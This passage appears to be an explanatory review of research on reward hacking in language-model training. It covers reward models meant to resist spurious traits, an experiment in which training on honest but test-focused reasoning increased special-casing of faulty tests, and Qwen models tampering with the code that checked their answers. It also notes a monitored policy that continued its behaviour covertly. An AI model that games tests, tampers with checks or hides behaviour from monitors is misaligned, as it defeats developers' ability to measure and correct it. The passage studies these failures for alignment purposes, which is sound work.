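Hahm and colleagues then tested three reward models designed to resist spurious patterns. InfoRM limits how much information about an answer is used to score it, to try to exclude irrelevant features. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds rearranged training data to help separate the content that answers the prompt from irrelevant features.

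After PPO training, the keyword rates and the win rates against the original policy were:

| Reward model | Highest keyword rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

A policy compared with itself has a win rate of 50%, so WARM's win rate rose by more than 40 points. InfoRM's rose by 14 points, at most 35% as much, but its keyword rate still rose 49% as much as WARM's. RRM kept at most half of WARM's gain in win rate and 59% of its rise in keyword rate. Both methods therefore removed a larger share of the improvement in quality than of the unwanted rise in keyword rate. With best-of-N selection, they had no advantage over WARM, because their keyword and win rates rose almost exactly as WARM's did.

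Iterated RLHF worked slowly, even though the researchers kept all earlier comparisons and restarted each round from the original policy, the choices that had worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The keyword spread as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then, most new pairs had the keyword in both answers, so training on them improved the reward model's judgement of quality without favouring the keyword. But quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

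Developers could address the cause more directly by adding matched pairs to the training data, which would teach the reward model not to reward the trait. Hahm and colleagues used such pairs, with similar content, to test their reward models. The policy would still need good answers without the trait to learn from, such as examples written by people or another model.

More trusted comparisons of the usual kind would not help, because the existing labels are already right. Selecting pairs where the policy and reward disagree would also tend to miss the trait once the policy is likely to produce it and the reward scores it highly.

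### Hacking learned from honest answers

In the alignment tampering experiments, the unwanted trait was visible in the answers that training rewarded. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, vgillioz and turntrout (2025) removed every visible hack from the training data and still produced a model that hacked more.

They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems together with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, a solution had to treat the faulty case as a special exception, and the researchers counted this as a hack. They created the training data in four steps:

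1. Instruct the model to pass the tests even if this requires special-casing. With this instruction, 28% of its solutions were hacks.
2. Sample ten solutions to each problem and select one that an LLM judge doesn't classify as a hack.
3. Remove any remaining hacks and check the data by hand. This left 146 examples.
4. Delete the instruction from the prompts and fine-tune the model on its own honest solutions.

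The researchers call the last step *re-contextualisation*. They compared it with training that kept the instruction, and tested every model on new problems of the same kind:

| Training solutions | Instruction during training | Hacking after training |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | Kept | Lower than before |
| All honest | Deleted | Significantly higher than before |
| All hacks | Kept | Slightly higher than with honest solutions and no instruction |
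| All hacks | Deleted | Highest |

Misbehaviour probably persists because the model learned from the reasoning as well as from the final code. The reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the honest solutions, and in 32% the model stated an intention to pass them. One problem was to find the smallest of three numbers, but a faulty test expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to satisfy that test, then wrote a correct solution. With the instruction deleted, such examples teach a model to think about special-casing without being asked.

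"Perfect" here means only free of hacks. One of the ten randomly chosen solutions the researchers published has an ordinary bug. It should count the swaps needed to sort a list of ones and zeros, but it returns 0 for the list [1, 0], which needs one swap.

Readers of the post proposed several other explanations:

- **Missed hacks.** The judge may have let some hacks through. The researchers had found and removed two or three by hand, and they saw the same effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.
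- **Selection of problems.** Filtering might leave mostly problems on which hacking is difficult, where merely talking about it is the closest thing to a hack. Sampling ten solutions per problem weakens this explanation, because it usually supplied an honest solution even when hacks were common.
- **Distillation of the prompt.** Training a model on outputs produced under a prompt, with the prompt removed, is a known way to make the prompt's effect permanent. This describes the method well. What surprised the researchers is that the effect survived the removal of every output that followed the instruction to hack.
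- **Hidden traces of the original model.** A model can pick up traits from another model's outputs even when the text seems unrelated to them, mostly if the two share the same origin. When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same data, deleting the instruction always led to more hacking than keeping it. Hidden traces are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Training without the instruction increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often before this training. One reader suggested that honest examples encourage the model to think about hacking but also show it deciding against hacking, and that the second effect would be stronger in a model that already thinks about hacking.

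Another reader objected to the comparison with training on hacks. That training kept the instruction, so the model may have learned to hack only when told to. The finding that honest data did almost as much harm is therefore weak evidence about hacks in ordinary training data. The experiment also didn't include training on the code without the reasoning, which would directly test whether the reasoning is responsible. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this test would be valuable. They do not think their mechanism explains why leading models hack today.

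In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could either solve arithmetic puzzles or tamper with the code that checked their solutions. The researchers added a sentence to the training prompt saying that the test would pass perfectly if the model made no errors. Two Qwen models tampered with the code almost 100% of the time when this sentence was present. When the researchers removed the sentence for testing, the tampering almost disappeared.

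The two results are consistent, though this is not a replication because the task, models and training method all differ. The Qwen models learned to hack in response to a sentence that was later absent, while GPT-4o-mini learned test-focused reasoning without the instruction that had originally prompted it. In both cases, the training prompt affected later behaviour at least as much as the honesty of the training answers did.

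Rewards based only on final answers also don't constrain the method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that such rewards teach models to guess an answer and check it, since this always earns more than giving up and as much as a real derivation. The paper recommends penalising the process as well as the outcome, but doesn't test this.

### What a correction has to specify

To correct a trait that comes with good answers, developers have to decide how bad the trait is compared with a loss of quality. For the policy whose good answers all praise a brand, suppose a good answer is worth 2 points more than a poor one. If the reward deducts 1 point for the praise, the good answers are still 1 point ahead, and training at β = 3 multiplies their odds by 20. If it deducts 3 points, the poor answers are 1 point ahead. If the policy never gives good answers without the praise, neither penalty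 will produce them, so the correction also has to supply examples.

When developers correct one bias, they should name the other traits that must not get worse and check them on a trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, using best-of-N selection or a short training run from at least two base policies. This check cannot rule out that the policy has replaced the corrected bias with one that wasn't measured.

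Detecting a fall in accuracy need not take many trusted labels. In the length-penalty experiment, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. Developers would need to grade about 170 answers from each of the two policies to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. Software can measure length and stated confidence without expert labels.

A correction that shrinks the reward scores without changing any ranking acts like a lower β, so the policy may seem safer only because it has moved less far from the base policy. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise reporting the size of the rewards before and after a correction. Developers can also compare policies at the same distance from the base policy.

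A correction may also need to cover the reasoning behind an answer and the prompt that produced it. Penalising suspicious reasoning may teach the policy to hide it. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work in which a monitored policy continued its behaviour covertly. For fine-tuning data, developers can instead leave out examples whose reasoning dwells on the tests. Azarbal and colleagues predicted that halving the mentions of tests would weaken their effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.
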